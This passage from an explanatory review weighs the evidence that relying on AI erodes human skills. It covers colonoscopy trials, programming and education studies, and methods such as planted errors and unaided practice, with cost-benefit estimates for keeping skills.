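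A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
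|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but almost none of the gain remains afterwards once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. Without that adjustment, they seem to have kept more than half of it. Three of the seven doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period, and those three had found fewer growths than most of the others from the start, so doctors who usually found more did a larger share of the examinations in that period.

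Pedersen and colleagues conclude that doctors neither gained nor lost skill. But their result for experienced doctors doesn't rule out a loss, because the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported. The AI also gave these doctors no measurable help, so they may never have come to depend on it.

AI might even improve beginners' skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors whose first training included AI had better results in later colonoscopies. However, the study covered only six doctors and relied on existing records. The colonoscopy studies don't establish whether AI weakens doctors' skills, and they give no reliable estimate of how much.

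### Programming and education

There is somewhat stronger evidence that people learn less when an AI does the work for them. *Brainrot* describes a study of workers learning new skills. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively, and they were not significantly faster. A programmer who can't read or debug code is also poorly equipped to supervise an agent that writes it.

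Studies of education show a similar pattern. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis of several studies in which people did better while they had generative AI. Once they lost access, they did no better than others and sometimes did worse.

For keeping skills, how people use the AI seems to matter more than how often they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with a simulated AI available only in the second. They asked for help more when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. But later performance was more closely related to how much of the reasoning people had done themselves than to how often they had asked. People who find puzzles hard may both ask for more help and reason less, so the AI may not have caused all of the difference.

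Surveys of confidence are weaker evidence, because people can lose confidence without losing skill. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the share of participants treating AI as part of their regular work rose from 19% to 65% over three surveys, and interprets changes in their confidence as skill erosion. But participants who used to be overconfident may just have become more realistic.

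### Ways to keep a skill

*AI as Teammate* says that lost skill can, in principle, be remedied simply by bringing back the practice that the AI displaced. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. The reasoning is sound, but both are proposals rather than results, and neither establishes how much practice is enough.

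Regular unaided work can also reveal a decline, but it takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies before introducing the AI and another 825 afterwards. A large department can collect that many, but a single doctor may take years to do so.

Planted errors give faster results. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who handles 1,000 cases will see about 20 errors, and nobody may know which they were. A manager who plants 20 errors knows how many the reviewer caught. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. The method measures attention and gives people practice at finding errors, but only the kinds that someone thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for people who supervise AI agents but have not tested it on those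 supervisors. Someone also has to remove the planted errors before the work goes to a customer or patient.

Another approach is to change how people use AI. The experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* gave people feedback on how they had been using a language model and what that meant for their own practice, and this reduced how much thinking they handed over. For instance, a learner might see that the AI had written the first step of their last eight solutions. The user still decides what to do with the feedback, so it should suit people who want to learn but may do little for an employee who only wants to finish work on time.

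### Skills worth giving up

Practice takes time and effort, and some skills are not worth keeping. Suppose a hospital does 5,000 colonoscopies a year, and its AI is unavailable for 50 of them. If its doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen by six percentage points, they will miss adenomas in about three more patients a year.

To prevent this, the hospital could have its doctors do one examination in ten without the AI. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the gain is that large here, 500 unaided examinations will miss adenomas in 72 more patients than examinations with the AI would, which is 24 times the harm done by the outages. The practice would do more good than harm only if it also raised the detection rate with the AI by about 1.5 percentage points. That is possible,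 since the doctor still has to steer the camera and judge what the AI flags. If the AI adds nothing, as with the experienced Norwegian doctors, the practice loses no detections, but the hospital also has little need for the AI.

Simulators and recorded cases avoid this harm. So does answering first, in fields such as radiology where that is possible.

There is a broader case against worrying about skill loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the field evidence for it as one contested study, an example from aviation and some small or correlational findings, and contrasts this with a large body of pooled evidence from earlier technologies that points the other way. If Emanuel and his co-authors are right about where medicine is heading, maintaining doctors' ability to overrule the AI would be a waste of money in some areas.

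That argument is strongest where an AI is reliable, always available and easy to check by other means. Few people need to calculate square roots by hand, because calculators almost never get them wrong. The argument is weaker for a language model whose mistakes are hard to predict, because someone has to know enough to recognise them.

It also applies more to people who already have the skill than to those who have yet to learn it. An experienced accountant loses little by letting an AI write up routine entries, but a trainee who has never made those entries may not notice that a total is ten times too large. When the accountant retires, the firm will need someone who can notice such errors.
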